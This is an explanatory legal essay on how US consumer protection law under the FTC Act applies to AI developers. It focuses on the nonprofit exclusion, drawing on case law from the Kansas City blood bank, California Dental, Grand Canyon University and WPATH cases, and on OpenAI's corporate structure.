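# Which AI developers and activities US consumer protection law can reach: nonprofits, internal use, free model releases and foreign companies

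## How consumer protection law applies to an AI developer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States. Congress created it in 1914, and it polices both competition between businesses and how businesses treat their customers. By statute it has five commissioners, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The states also have their own consumer protection laws and enforcers.

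The FTC's general statute, the FTC Act, applies to a company that sells a chatbot just as it applies to one that sells furnaces. But some AI developers are nonprofits or have a nonprofit in their structure. Some companies use models internally that no customer has used. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, known as its weights, for anyone to download for free, and some are based in China or Europe. Whether the FTC can act in these cases depends on a few words in the Act, most of which were written before electronic computers existed.

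### The words that decide who and what

The FTC's consumer protection work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. The prohibition doesn't specify who must comply, but the next paragraph limits whom the FTC can act against. It empowers the Commission to stop "persons, partnerships, or corporations" from using such practices. It exempts banks, airlines, common carriers and a few other businesses that have their own regulators, but contains no exemption for software.

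AI developers are nearly always organizations, so whether the law reaches one depends mainly on the definition of "corporation" in Section 4 of U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), as later amended. A company, trust or association counts if it is "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members". This condition applies whether or not the organization has shares, so a developer without shareholders can still be covered if it works for its own profit or its members' profit. The nonprofit exclusion comes from this definition, and courts have had to work out its limits case by case.

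### Deception and unfairness

The working definition of deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee, with two commissioners dissenting. Section 5 itself does not define the term. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. A common example is bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a cheap television that it does not really intend to sell and steers customers towards a more expensive one. The reasonableness requirement rules out far-fetched readings, so a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" that it bakes in the United States.

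The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived. It presumes that express claims are material, and it usually treats safety claims as material too. Omissions are harder to challenge, because an omission is deceptive only if the missing information was needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading people. The FTC accepts that sellers may lawfully leave out some information buyers would have wanted. A developer that advertises safety tests it never ran is therefore clearly open to a deception claim. One that never mentions testing may not be, although selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose.

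Section 5(n) sets the statutory test for unfairness. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. A practice can be unlawful under this test even if nobody lied. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness gives the example of a furnace company whose servicemen took apart home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services.

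The hardest requirement to apply to AI is that the harm be "substantial". The 1980 policy statement excludes harms that are "trivial or merely speculative", but a footnote includes a small harm to a large number of people, or "a significant risk of concrete harm". A lawyer arguing that the release of a dangerous model was unfair would rely on the footnote, and the developer's lawyer would rely on the main text. Neither the statute nor the policy statement settles whether a small chance of a very large disaster qualifies.

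The FTC has also chosen to hold back. In the same statement, it described denying a petition for a rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more expertise were already studying fluorocarbons. Its recent leadership has been even more cautious. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave his own view that the agency should use Section 5 only where a company undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test in Section 5(n). He also quoted an earlier dissent in which Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed treating a generative AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

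### How the statute reached its present scope

In 1914 the Act prohibited only "unfair methods of competition". Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. Senator Wheeler, one of the sponsors, said the consumer would now be "of equal concern before the law" with a merchant injured by a dishonest rival. The FTC believes the 1914 wording already covered most of this conduct, but after 1938 the agency could act against fraud on customers without presenting it as harm to competitors.

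The Act at that time covered only practices "in commerce", and the Supreme Court read the phrase literally in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). An Illinois candy maker was selling "break and take" packages, in which the amount of candy a buyer received depended on luck. The Court held that the FTC had no power over sales made wholly within Illinois, even though they hurt out-of-state manufacturers whom the FTC had barred from selling the same thing across state lines. Congress changed the phrase to "in or affecting commerce" in 1975, so an AI developer now gains little by arguing that all its activity took place in one state. If the FTC has trouble with such a case, it will be in showing an effect on consumers rather than on commerce.

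The 1994 amendment, which put the unfairness test into the statute, probably matters most for AI safety. In 1964 the FTC had listed three factors it considered in unfairness cases: injury to consumers, violation of public policy, and unethical or unscrupulous conduct. By 1980 it had dropped ethics as a separate ground. Congress then made consumer injury a requirement and provided that public policy "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness. The FTC therefore has to show that a laboratory's conduct injured consumers or was likely to. It cannot find the conduct unfair just because it was reckless or went against what the government has said it wants from AI companies.

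In 2006, Congress extended the Act's consumer provisions to practices in foreign commerce that foreseeably injure people in the United States or involve material conduct there. The law that made this extension is due to expire in September 2027.

### Investigating, suing and winning a remedy

The Act separates three powers that press reports tend to treat as one. The FTC's (2025) overview of its authority shows how differently they work.

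**Investigating.** The FTC investigates consumer cases mainly through civil investigative demands, which compel recipients to provide documents, testimony or written answers. It can serve these demands on companies outside the United States. A recipient may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a demand, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under Section 6(b), the agency can also order companies to file special reports, including for studies that have no enforcement purpose. The FTC can use either power without believing that anyone broke the law. An investigation, such as the one into leading AI companies in 2026, therefore does not establish that the companies broke the law or that the Act covers what they did.

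To bring a case, the Commission needs "reason to believe" that someone has violated or is violating the law. It can issue an administrative complaint, which goes to trial before an administrative law judge. The case then goes to the commissioners, and the company can appeal their decision to a federal court of appeals. Alternatively, the Commission can ask a federal district court for an injunction under Section 13(b), which covers a party that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. That wording fits a continuing practice better than a past incident. Many companies prefer to settle, and they can accept a binding order without admitting liability.

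A company that loses the administrative case is ordered to stop the conduct, but getting refunds for consumers is harder. For years the FTC asked district courts for an injunction and repayment together. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), which involved a payday lender that had been ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The Court held unanimously that the power to seek an injunction under Section 13(b) does not include the power to seek restitution. To get refunds for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC must now finish the administrative case, wait for any appeals to end, and then persuade a district court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

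Civil penalties are available in even fewer cases. The FTC can seek them from a company that breaks an existing order or an FTC trade regulation rule, but not for a first violation of Section 5 itself. It can also seek them from a company that knowingly does what the Commission has already condemned in a case against someone else, but only if that case was litigated to a final order. Since 1994 a settlement has not been enough, so an AI company's settlement with the FTC binds that company but does not expose its competitors to penalties.

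### Five questions for any case

With this much law in hand, a lawyer can test any AI developer and any activity by asking five questions in order.

1. **Does the Act cover the actor?** For an organization, this depends on whether it carries on business for its own profit or that of its members.
2. **Did the act touch consumers?** A deception case needs consumers whom the practice was likely to mislead, and an unfairness case needs consumers whom it injured or was likely to injure. The word is fairly roomy. In its lawsuit against Air AI, which Mufarrige described, the FTC treated as consumers the business owners who had bought a "conversational AI" product on promises of large profits.
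3. **Does it matter that nobody paid?** Neither test mentions a price. In 1973 the FTC obtained a consent agreement from Philip Morris over free sample razor blades that the company had given out in such a way that small children could get hold of them. No court ruled on that theory.
4. **Is the link to the United States strong enough?** Injury to people in the country will do, and so will material conduct there.
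5. **If the FTC cannot act, who can?** The FTC's chart of enforcement powers gives neither the states nor private parties any power to enforce the FTC Act. Anyone else has to find another law.

The FTC has no case if the law doesn't cover the developer, if no consumers are involved, or if there is no American link. It can still have a case when nobody paid, though the lack of payment can make it harder to identify an injury or a consumer.

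Consumer protection law would clearly apply to an ordinary California stock corporation that sells a chatbot for $20 a month and falsely advertises that an independent laboratory tested it and found it safe for teenagers, when no laboratory had tested it at all.

The company operates for its shareholders' profit, so the Act covers it. Parents saw the advertisements and bought subscriptions. The advertisements made an express claim about safety, so the FTC can presume that the claim was material, and it was reasonable for a parent to believe it. Because the subscribers paid, the case raises no question about free products. The company and its customers are in the United States.

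Consumer protection law applies to AI systems as it does to other products. Mufarrige recounted that in 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed nearly 99% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when the tool did no better than chance. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a developer that secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The commissioners voted 2–0 to make the request. The law firm Reed Smith (2026), in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, points out that under the draft's express terms, AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

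A state attorney general, as well as the FTC, could probably bring a case, under state law. The advocacy group TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) argues that Section 5 displaces a state law only if the two are incompatible. The FTC's draft treats Colorado's AI statute as displaced where it conflicts with federal regulation. Both positions require a real conflict, and a state ban on fabricating laboratory tests does not conflict with the FTC Act.

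In the easy case, where a company made up a laboratory test, the FTC would demand the test records, learn that there were none, and very likely obtain an order against the claim. Refunds could come through a settlement. Cleo AI, a cash advance company, agreed to pay $17 million in 2025 after the FTC accused it of misleading customers about how much money they could get and how fast. Without a settlement, the FTC would have to go through the slow process of an administrative case and then a district court case. In district court, the company would struggle to deny that it had been dishonest. There would be no civil penalty under Section 5 for the original lie. If the company kept making the claim after the order became final, each violation would carry a penalty, and each day it continued to disobey the order could count as a separate violation.

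## Testing whether a nonprofit falls under the FTC Act

A nonprofit may earn money but may not pay its earnings out to owners. State law gives it that form, and federal tax law often exempts it from income tax. Section 4 of the FTC Act tests for profit to the organization itself or to its members, so the result depends on who gains from the work. The section doesn't mention nonprofit form or tax exemption.

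The half of the test about members is fairly settled. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the FTC can act against a nonprofit that brings its members real business gains. But the Court has never decided when a nonprofit carries on business for its *own* profit, and two lower courts have rejected the FTC's answers. If a nonprofit AI developer has no members in business, whether the FTC can act against it depends almost entirely on this unsettled question.

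### The Kansas City blood bank

In 1962 the FTC accused a nonprofit blood bank in Kansas City, the area's hospital association and some pathologists of conspiring against two commercial blood banks. According to the complaint, they refused to use the commercial banks' blood and told the banks' customers that hospitals would not accept it. An FTC hearing examiner found that there had been a plan and that the people behind it thought trading in blood was immoral. In 1966 the Commission ordered them to stop, with two of its five members dissenting. The case was about competition, but the FTC Act's definition of "corporation" is the same for consumer protection.

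The FTC gave "profit" two meanings to explain how an organization that cannot distribute profits could be in business for profit. For a company with shares, profit meant gain that would eventually reach the shareholders. An organization without shares counted as for-profit if it charged fees or dues and could spend any surplus on its own survival or growth.

In *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1969), Judge Matthes rejected that reading for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Any charity can use a surplus to expand, so under the FTC's theory every charity that took in more than it spent would be a for-profit business. He quoted Philip Elman, one of the dissenting FTC commissioners, who had observed that a religious association may sell cookies at a church bazaar and still be a nonprofit, as long as the income goes to its purposes and not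 to its members.

Matthes also compared Section 4 with other statutes. The antitrust laws known as the Sherman and Clayton Acts apply to corporations of every kind, and a provision of the Robinson-Patman Act expressly exempts charities when they buy supplies for their own use. In the FTC Act, Congress neither covered every corporation nor expressly exempted charities. It knew that some nonprofits were fronts for business, because in 1914 the head of the FTC's predecessor agency had warned a senator that trade associations claiming to seek no profit were a convenient way to fix prices. Matthes concluded that Congress wanted to cover such associations and leave out real charities, and that courts would have to tell them apart case by case.

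The blood bank was an easy case by that standard. Its charter gave it charitable purposes, barred any individual from sharing in its earnings, and required that its assets go to other nonprofit bodies if it closed. It followed those rules in practice, never distributing money to members, directors or officers, and its receipts did not cover its expenses and loan repayments. The court held that the FTC has no jurisdiction over a nonprofit that is organized only for charitable purposes, actually pursues only those purposes, and makes no profit, in the ordinary sense of the word, for itself or its members.

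The court said it would look at what the organization was "in law and in fact", so a nonprofit charter alone does not put an organization outside the FTC Act. But the FTC has the burden of proving that the organization is covered.

The FTC also tried to avoid the exclusion by naming officers, administrators and pathologists in its order, because Section 5 applies to "persons" whether or not they seek profit. Matthes refused to let the agency control a charity by giving orders to its staff. He stressed that these people were volunteers in a community programme and gained nothing from it in their own occupations. An executive with a financial stake in a nonprofit's activities would have a weaker defence, and the FTC relied on that difference in a case against a university's president fifty-five years later.

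### Associations that help their members earn

The FTC has had much more success against nonprofits whose members are in business. It brought cases against trade associations as early as 1918. In 1975 it won a consumer deception case against the National Commission on Egg Nutrition, a nonprofit that made health claims to calm public fears about eggs. The Seventh Circuit held that the group was organized for the profit of the egg industry and that the FTC had jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not avoid the FTC Act by having a jointly funded nonprofit tell the public that their products are safe.

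Professional bodies are harder to classify, because they also educate their members and serve the public. In December 1975, the FTC filed a complaint against the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members were then just over half of licensed US physicians. The AMA's ethical rules restricted advertising, soliciting patients and some kinds of contract between doctors and health plans. The AMA replied that it was a nonprofit corporation and that the FTC had no power over it.

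The Second Circuit disagreed. In *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), Judge Bonsal noted that the AMA had amended its charter in 1902 to include protecting "the material interests of the medical profession". It lobbied for laws that it thought might make its members money, and it gave them business advice, including on insurance plans. These activities brought the AMA within the Act even if they were secondary to its charitable and social work. Bonsal thought the blood bank decision did not help the AMA because it concerned an organization run as a charity. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1982, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent.

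That precedent involved the California Dental Association, a nonprofit whose roughly 19,000 members made up about three-quarters of the state's practising dentists. Its code of ethics forbade false or misleading advertising. The FTC alleged that the association enforced the code so broadly that it also stopped dentists from truthfully advertising discounts or the quality of their work.

The FTC's *Brief for the Respondent* shows that members gained directly. Dentists who bought malpractice insurance through the association's subsidiary saved at least $1,000 a year compared with other plans. The association's public relations campaigns brought in new patients worth an average of $6,000 a year. The association estimated that a selection of its services could be worth about $22,000 to $65,000 to a member. In the last year for which it reported public service spending, it spent 65% of its budget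 on direct services to members and 7% on public service.

In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), Justice Souter wrote that the Act covers an association that provides substantial economic benefit to its for-profit members. All nine justices agreed on this point. The association does not have to work solely to raise its members' incomes, and Souter declined to require that any minimum share of its activity do so. He thought the statute required less than the FTC's earlier test, under which a "substantial part" of an organization's total activities had to bring its members money.

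He required a "proximate relation to lucre", meaning that the link between what the organization does and what its members earn has to be fairly direct. A nonprofit is not covered merely because its members are profit-making companies. One devoted solely to professional education may fall outside the Act, even though better-trained professionals presumably earn more. The dental association easily met the requirement because it arranged cheap insurance and finance for its members and also lobbied, litigated and advertised on their behalf.

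Souter argued that this fitted the purpose of the law. A nonprofit that works for businesses has the same incentive to deceive as they do. It may also be better placed to do it, because the public is less suspicious of an association, such as one for dentists, than of its members. In Souter's words, the nonprofit "would enjoy the screen of superficial disinterest".

A finding that the FTC has jurisdiction over a nonprofit doesn't mean that the nonprofit broke the law. In the dental association's case, the Court found jurisdiction but sent the case back because the lower court had analysed the advertising rules too quickly.

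A footnote in the opinion matters more for AI developers than the holding. In it, Souter expressly left undecided whether the FTC can act against nonprofits that bring no profit to business members but run annual surpluses, engage in significant commerce or compete with for-profit companies. The case did not raise that question because the members were dentists, who are plainly in business. He added that the Act might cover various ideas of profit. A nonprofit that sells access to a language model in competition with commercial developers could fit all three descriptions, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act covers such a nonprofit.

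### The FTC's two-part inquiry

The FTC uses its own two-part test to decide whether a nonprofit falls outside the Act. The nonprofit's activities must be adequately connected to the public purpose it claims, and its net proceeds must go to public rather than private interests.

Both parts of the test draw on the blood bank decision, in which the court looked at the purposes the organization actually pursued and then at what happened to the money. In 1994 the Commission applied the test to the College Football Association, a group of universities that negotiated television contracts for their football games. Selling broadcast rights is clearly commercial, but the proceeds went to universities, and the Commission dismissed its own complaint for lack of jurisdiction.

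The FTC restated the test in 2024, when it explained its rule against noncompete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. Hospitals had asked whether the rule would apply to them, and the FTC replied that tax-exempt status did not automatically take an organization outside its jurisdiction. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, on grounds unrelated to nonprofits, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. The passage on nonprofits is therefore not binding, but it is a recent and full account of how the agency reads Section 4.

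Suppose a nonprofit institute trains a language model, sells access to it, and ends the year with a $3 million surplus, which it spends on further research. Its website falsely claims that an outside laboratory tested the model for safety. The law on deception is meant to stop false claims like this one, so the main question is whether the FTC Act covers the institute.

The institute's use of its money is not a problem if its research is open to the public and nobody receives more than a reasonable salary. The connection between its activity and its purpose is less certain. If the institute exists to make AI useful to schools and sells mainly to them, the sales are part of its mission. Sales of a general chatbot to the public, by an institute that exists to study AI safety, only fund the mission. Elman's example of a church bazaar suggests that raising money this way is acceptable. But a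 bazaar is a sideline, and Matthes quoted an earlier decision that a corporation is run for profit only if profit-making is more than an incidental part of its existence. Profit-making is hardly incidental for an institute that depends on chatbot subscriptions.

In the states of the Eighth Circuit the institute would probably win, because the court there rejected the idea that a surplus kept for growth is profit. Elsewhere the FTC could cite the Supreme Court's footnote and argue that the question is open. The FTC's own past statements probably wouldn't help it much, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge can reject the FTC's reading of Section 4. The holding on dentists is less vulnerable to this change, since Souter found the FTC's reading clearly the better one and had no need to defer to it.

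### When a company stands behind the nonprofit

If the institute paid most of its revenue to a company run by its founder, it would fall under the FTC Act by the FTC's test, because the proceeds would go to a private interest. The FTC made this argument in court against Grand Canyon University in Arizona and lost.

The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024) summarised the FTC's allegations in *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules*. The company Grand Canyon Education bought the university in 2004 and ran it for profit. In 2014 it chartered a nonprofit corporation in Arizona, and in 2018 it transferred the campus and trademarks to that nonprofit, which agreed to pay more than $870 million plus 6% annual interest. The nonprofit also agreed to buy marketing, student counselling, technology, accounting and many other services only from the company. The price was 60%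 of the university's adjusted gross revenue, regardless of what the services cost to provide. Brian Mueller was president of the university as well as chief executive and chairman of the company, and his pay included stock incentives tied to the company's results.

The university advertised that it had gone back to its "Non-Profit Roots". Mueller told investors that the nonprofit label was a great advantage, because high schools that had turned away the university's recruiters now let them in. In 2019 the Department of Education refused to treat the university as a nonprofit, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the department had applied the wrong legal standard.

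The FTC sued the university, the company and Mueller for deceiving students about the university's nonprofit status and the cost of a doctorate, and for unlawful telemarketing. It argued that the university was a "corporation" under Section 4 because it existed to benefit its founder and its president. In the FTC's view, a genuine nonprofit does not divert its earnings to insiders.

In August 2024 the federal district court in Arizona dismissed the Section 5 and telemarketing claims against the university. The judge first noted that the tax code requires a charity to be both organized and operated for charitable purposes, whereas Section 4 refers only to how an entity is organized. He thought this difference suggested that the university's nonprofit charter might settle the matter. He acknowledged in a footnote that several courts had considered more than the charter, and said he disagreed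 with them.

The judge then decided the case on a narrower ground. Section 4 refers to an organization's "own" profit and to the profit of its members. Mueller was not a member of the university, and the company's gains were not the university's own. The judge reasoned that the word "own" would have no effect if profit for insiders, officers and related businesses counted. He called the question "debatable" and accepted that there might be persuasive policy reasons to let the FTC pursue such nonprofits, but thought he had to apply the statute as Congress wrote it.

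Tushnet was not persuaded by the Arizona court's ruling, because agency law, which governs when one person acts for another, sometimes treats an insider's interest as the organization's own. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the blood bank decision, on which nonprofits usually rely. In that decision, Matthes wrote that a charter alone does not settle the question, and he quoted Elman, who accepted that the FTC could act against a nonprofit that for-profit corporations used as their tool. The Arizona court's reading gives the most protection to the nonprofits that most need oversight, those that earn a great deal and pass it to someone who deliberately avoids becoming a member.

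The FTC's claims against the company and Mueller still went forward, including the claim that the word "nonprofit" was deceptive. The defendants argued that the word was accurate because Arizona and the tax authorities recognized the university as a nonprofit. The court replied that deception depends on what a reasonable consumer would understand, and that prospective students might take "nonprofit" to mean something other than legal status. It also let the FTC pursue claims over statements on the university's website, because the company had allegedly prepared all the marketing.

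The FTC could also proceed against Mueller personally, since he had authority over the company and had helped to set up its relations with the university. His position was very different from that of the Kansas City volunteers. In the case of the imaginary institute, the FTC could still proceed against the founder's company over a false safety claim if the company wrote the claim. It could also proceed against the founder if he controlled what the claim said and knew or recklessly ignored that it was false. His authority over the company would be enough for the FTC to get an order against him, but not to get money from him.

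In August 2025 the FTC dropped the rest of the case, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling on the university. The ruling came from one district judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. But it is the most detailed recent treatment of the phrase "its own profit", and the next nonprofit that the FTC accuses of being a front will certainly cite it.

### When the members are the ones who profit

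In its main current case against a nonprofit, the FTC's argument for jurisdiction relies on the group's members. In June 2026 the agency and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which publishes clinical guidelines, over its statements about the evidence for and risks of gender transition treatment for minors. WPATH defends the statements as professional consensus.

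The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that most of WPATH's members work in fields related to these treatments, and that its clinician members earn money by providing them. The main benefit it describes is insurance coverage. American insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". WPATH has called the treatments medically necessary since 2008, has urged insurers to cover them, and published a presentation on how insurers should change their policies after its 2022 guidelines. The FTC also quoted drafters of the guidelines discussing reimbursement and pending lawsuits.

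These allegations closely follow the dental case. The Supreme Court listed lobbying, litigation, marketing and public relations among the activities that brought the dentists' association within the Act, and the FTC alleged that WPATH does all of these for its members. The FTC also alleged that WPATH itself profits from its standing as the leading authority in the field. This second allegation would raise the question that the Supreme Court left open, but the FTC does not need it if the allegation about members succeeds.

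WPATH has disputed the FTC's authority from the start. When it sued the agency in February over a demand for documents, WPATH (2026) said it operated exclusively for charitable and educational purposes. It has the tax status of a charity, whereas the dental association had that of a business league. In a statement released with the suit, WPATH (2026) denied that the FTC had any jurisdiction over it or its noncommercial speech.

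In the Texas case, WPATH also argued in its *Motion to Dismiss or, in the Alternative, Transfer* (2026) that it makes no statements to consumers. That argument is about whether consumers were involved, not whether the Act covers WPATH. The FTC responds that WPATH intends families to consult the guidelines and gives doctors claims to repeat to those families.

The FTC's *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argued that the Act's coverage "turns on whom the organization is designed to profit, not on its tax status". This claim has good support in cases about profit to members, since Souter looked at what the dentists' association did for its members and gave its tax exemption no weight. The claim would be much more doubtful in a case about an organization's own profit, where the Arizona judge gave the charter and tax status a great deal of weight.

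It is harder for the FTC to show that the benefit is direct. A dentist could count the $1,000 saved on insurance, but a surgeon who belongs to WPATH gains if an insurer reads the guidelines, changes its policy and pays for an operation the patient could not otherwise have afforded. The FTC has to show that this is more than the general advantage any profession gets from good guidelines, since Souter said that an organization devoted only to professional education may be outside the Act. The FTC's best evidence is the alleged campaign to change insurers' policies, because it looks more like lobbying than teaching.

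The FTC also tried to use its jurisdiction to answer WPATH's free speech defence. The First Amendment strongly protects scientific and political opinion, but not misleading commercial speech. The FTC reasoned that because lobbying and marketing for members bring a nonprofit under the Act, such speech must be "in or affecting commerce". That is true under the statute, but it doesn't make every guideline from a covered organization commercial speech under the First Amendment. The FTC seems to have recognized this, because in its brief it also applied the usual tests for commercial speech, including whether the speaker had an economic motive.

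Massachusetts and other states filed a brief in support of WPATH. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, they object that the case recasts professional recommendations as consumer fraud and intrudes on the states' traditional power to regulate medicine. If a guideline became commercial whenever the people who followed it earned fees, few professional bodies would be outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

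The judge denied the original motions to dismiss as moot after the FTC and the states filed an amended complaint on August 18, 2026, so he did not decide any of these questions. WPATH filed new motions on September 8, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings, and the FTC filed its opposition on September 29, as Brewer (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. At this stage the judge has to assume that the FTC's factual allegations are true. If he lets the case continue, he will have decided only that those allegations, if true, would bring WPATH within the Act, and the FTC will still have to prove them.

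In AI, the WPATH case matters most to associations of developers. A nonprofit that large AI companies set up to write safety standards could say, as WPATH does, that it publishes expert opinion. If it also certified its members' models and promoted the certificate to customers, the FTC would have a stronger case than it has against WPATH, because the gain to members would be easy to trace. For an institute that published the same standards but had no members selling AI, FTC jurisdiction would depend on the unsettled question of whether the institute itself profits.

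### Whether Congress should keep the exclusion

The oldest argument for the exclusion is that charities are different from businesses. Their officers are often volunteers, and any surplus goes back into the work. The blood bank's supporters had broken no promise to a customer and would not profit. They believed that blood should not be sold, and the FTC treated them as conspirators in restraint of trade. Because the FTC's job is to protect markets, it may be a poor judge of people who object to selling something at all.

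The strongest modern argument for excluding nonprofits from the FTC Act is that the exclusion protects their speech. Nonprofits publish much of what the public reads about science and policy, including a lot of criticism of AI companies. If the FTC could treat a nonprofit's disputed claims as deceptive, an administration could use that power against organizations it disliked. WPATH said that the FTC's document demand had discouraged it and its members from speaking before any court had decided whether the agency had jurisdiction.

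If Congress repealed the exclusion, the First Amendment would still give nonprofits some protection. But an organization usually raises a constitutional defence after an investigation has begun and it has already incurred legal fees. An organization that is clearly outside the Act can object much earlier.

One argument for repealing the nonprofit exemption is that being deceived by a nonprofit is no better for consumers than being deceived by a company. Mueller's remarks to investors suggest that the nonprofit label can even make deception easier, as Souter supposed. Repeal would also put competitors on the same footing. The FTC can now act against a commercial developer that makes up a safety test, but it may be unable to act against a nonprofit that does the same while selling a similar model.

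The FTC has asked Congress for authority over nonprofits more than once, mostly in connection with data security. In its 2014 request, it testified that many reported data breaches had happened at nonprofit universities and health systems. It repeated the request in 2019, when it also asked for authority over common carriers and for civil penalties. These proposals were for a data security law and would have left the general definition in Section 4 unchanged. The reasoning still applies to AI, because a person whose medical records leak from a chatbot suffers the same harm whether or not the operator is a nonprofit.

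Congress could also amend the exclusion without repealing it. The obvious change would be to cover organizations that are "organized or operated" for profit, so that a charter alone would no longer protect a sham nonprofit. That would not reverse the Grand Canyon result, however, because the judge's narrower ground was that profit for insiders is not the organization's own profit. Congress would also have to cover private benefit to officers, founders and related companies, as it has done in the tax code. This amendment would have covered the university as the FTC described it, but not the Kansas City blood bank. It also would not cover the hypothetical institute that spends its whole surplus on research, even if its claims about safety testing were false.

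## AI organizations with nonprofit parts

OpenAI is a company that a charity controls. The Allen Institute for AI is a charity that trains and releases its own models, and METR is a charity that tests models other developers have built. The FTC can plainly sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, but would have a hard time suing the other two. It can demand documents from all three.

### OpenAI's charity and its company

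OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. The nonprofit controlled this arm and capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

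The Foundation would keep control of the company even if it sold its whole 26% stake. It holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions, according to Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition that wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned public offering, or attach conditions to it, until the company discloses more about these arrangements. On their account, the charity would still control the company after the offering.

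Section 4 of the FTC Act applies to each organization separately, so a lawyer first has to establish which one engaged in the conduct. OpenAI Group sells ChatGPT for its shareholders' profit. If it lies in an advertisement for ChatGPT, the Act covers the lie, even though a charity controls the company.

The answer was the same before the restructuring. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots, and addressed OpenAI's order to the operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The cap on returns would not have given that company much of a defence, since a hundredfold return is still profit. OpenAI's warning to investors that the arm might never make a profit, and that they should think of their money as something like a donation, would not have helped much either, because many businesses that seek a profit never make one.

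The Foundation is harder to reach. Suppose its safety committee publishes a report saying that a new model passed an outside test that never took place. Because the Foundation has no members in business, the FTC would have to show that it operates for its own profit. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in 2025. Under the Kansas City blood bank decision, however, money that a charity actually spends on its charitable purposes is not profit, and the court set no upper limit on the amount.

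The FTC would do better to focus on the company's role in the report. If OpenAI Group wrote the report or quoted it to customers, the FTC could sue the company for its own conduct, just as a court allowed it to pursue Grand Canyon Education over marketing for the nonprofit university.

The date of a statement can also matter. OpenAI was still only a nonprofit in February 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 model and held back the full version because of the risk of misuse. A false claim about GPT-2 in that announcement would have raised the question of whether consumer protection law reaches nonprofits, but a similar claim about ChatGPT four years later would not have.

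### When the FTC treats affiliates as one enterprise

If several companies operate as a single business, the FTC can hold each of them liable for what the others did. Courts call this a common enterprise. They look at whether the same people control the companies, whether the companies share offices and staff, whether they pool their money and advertise together, and whether there is any real distinction between them. No single factor is decisive, and ownership alone isn't enough, because the law normally treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate.

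The doctrine developed in cases about closely linked companies run by the same few people, such as the watch sellers in *Delaware Watch Co. v. FTC* (1964). It fits OpenAI less well because the Foundation has its own assets and makes its own grants. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, which would help the FTC, but the agency would still need evidence that the two organizations mixed their money or their work.

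Even with that evidence, the nonprofit exclusion might still block the FTC, because the common enterprise doctrine determines who is liable for a violation, not whom the FTC can sue under Section 4. The FTC has had some success in looking at a nonprofit and its affiliate together. In 2003 it sued AmeriDebt, a nonprofit credit counsellor, which it accused of passing clients' money to a for-profit affiliate, and a federal judge in Maryland let the case go ahead in 2004. The Arizona judge in the Grand Canyon case took a much narrower view of Section 4, and no appeals court has chosen between the two views.

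The FTC has little need to win this argument in OpenAI's case, because the company has the customers and the revenue. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction against the company would also bind anyone who knew about it and worked with the company to disobey it. So the Foundation could not use its power over the board to make the company repeat a claim that a court had banned.

### Public benefit corporations

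Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which the Delaware statute defines as a for-profit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. The shareholders can still receive dividends and sell their shares at a gain.

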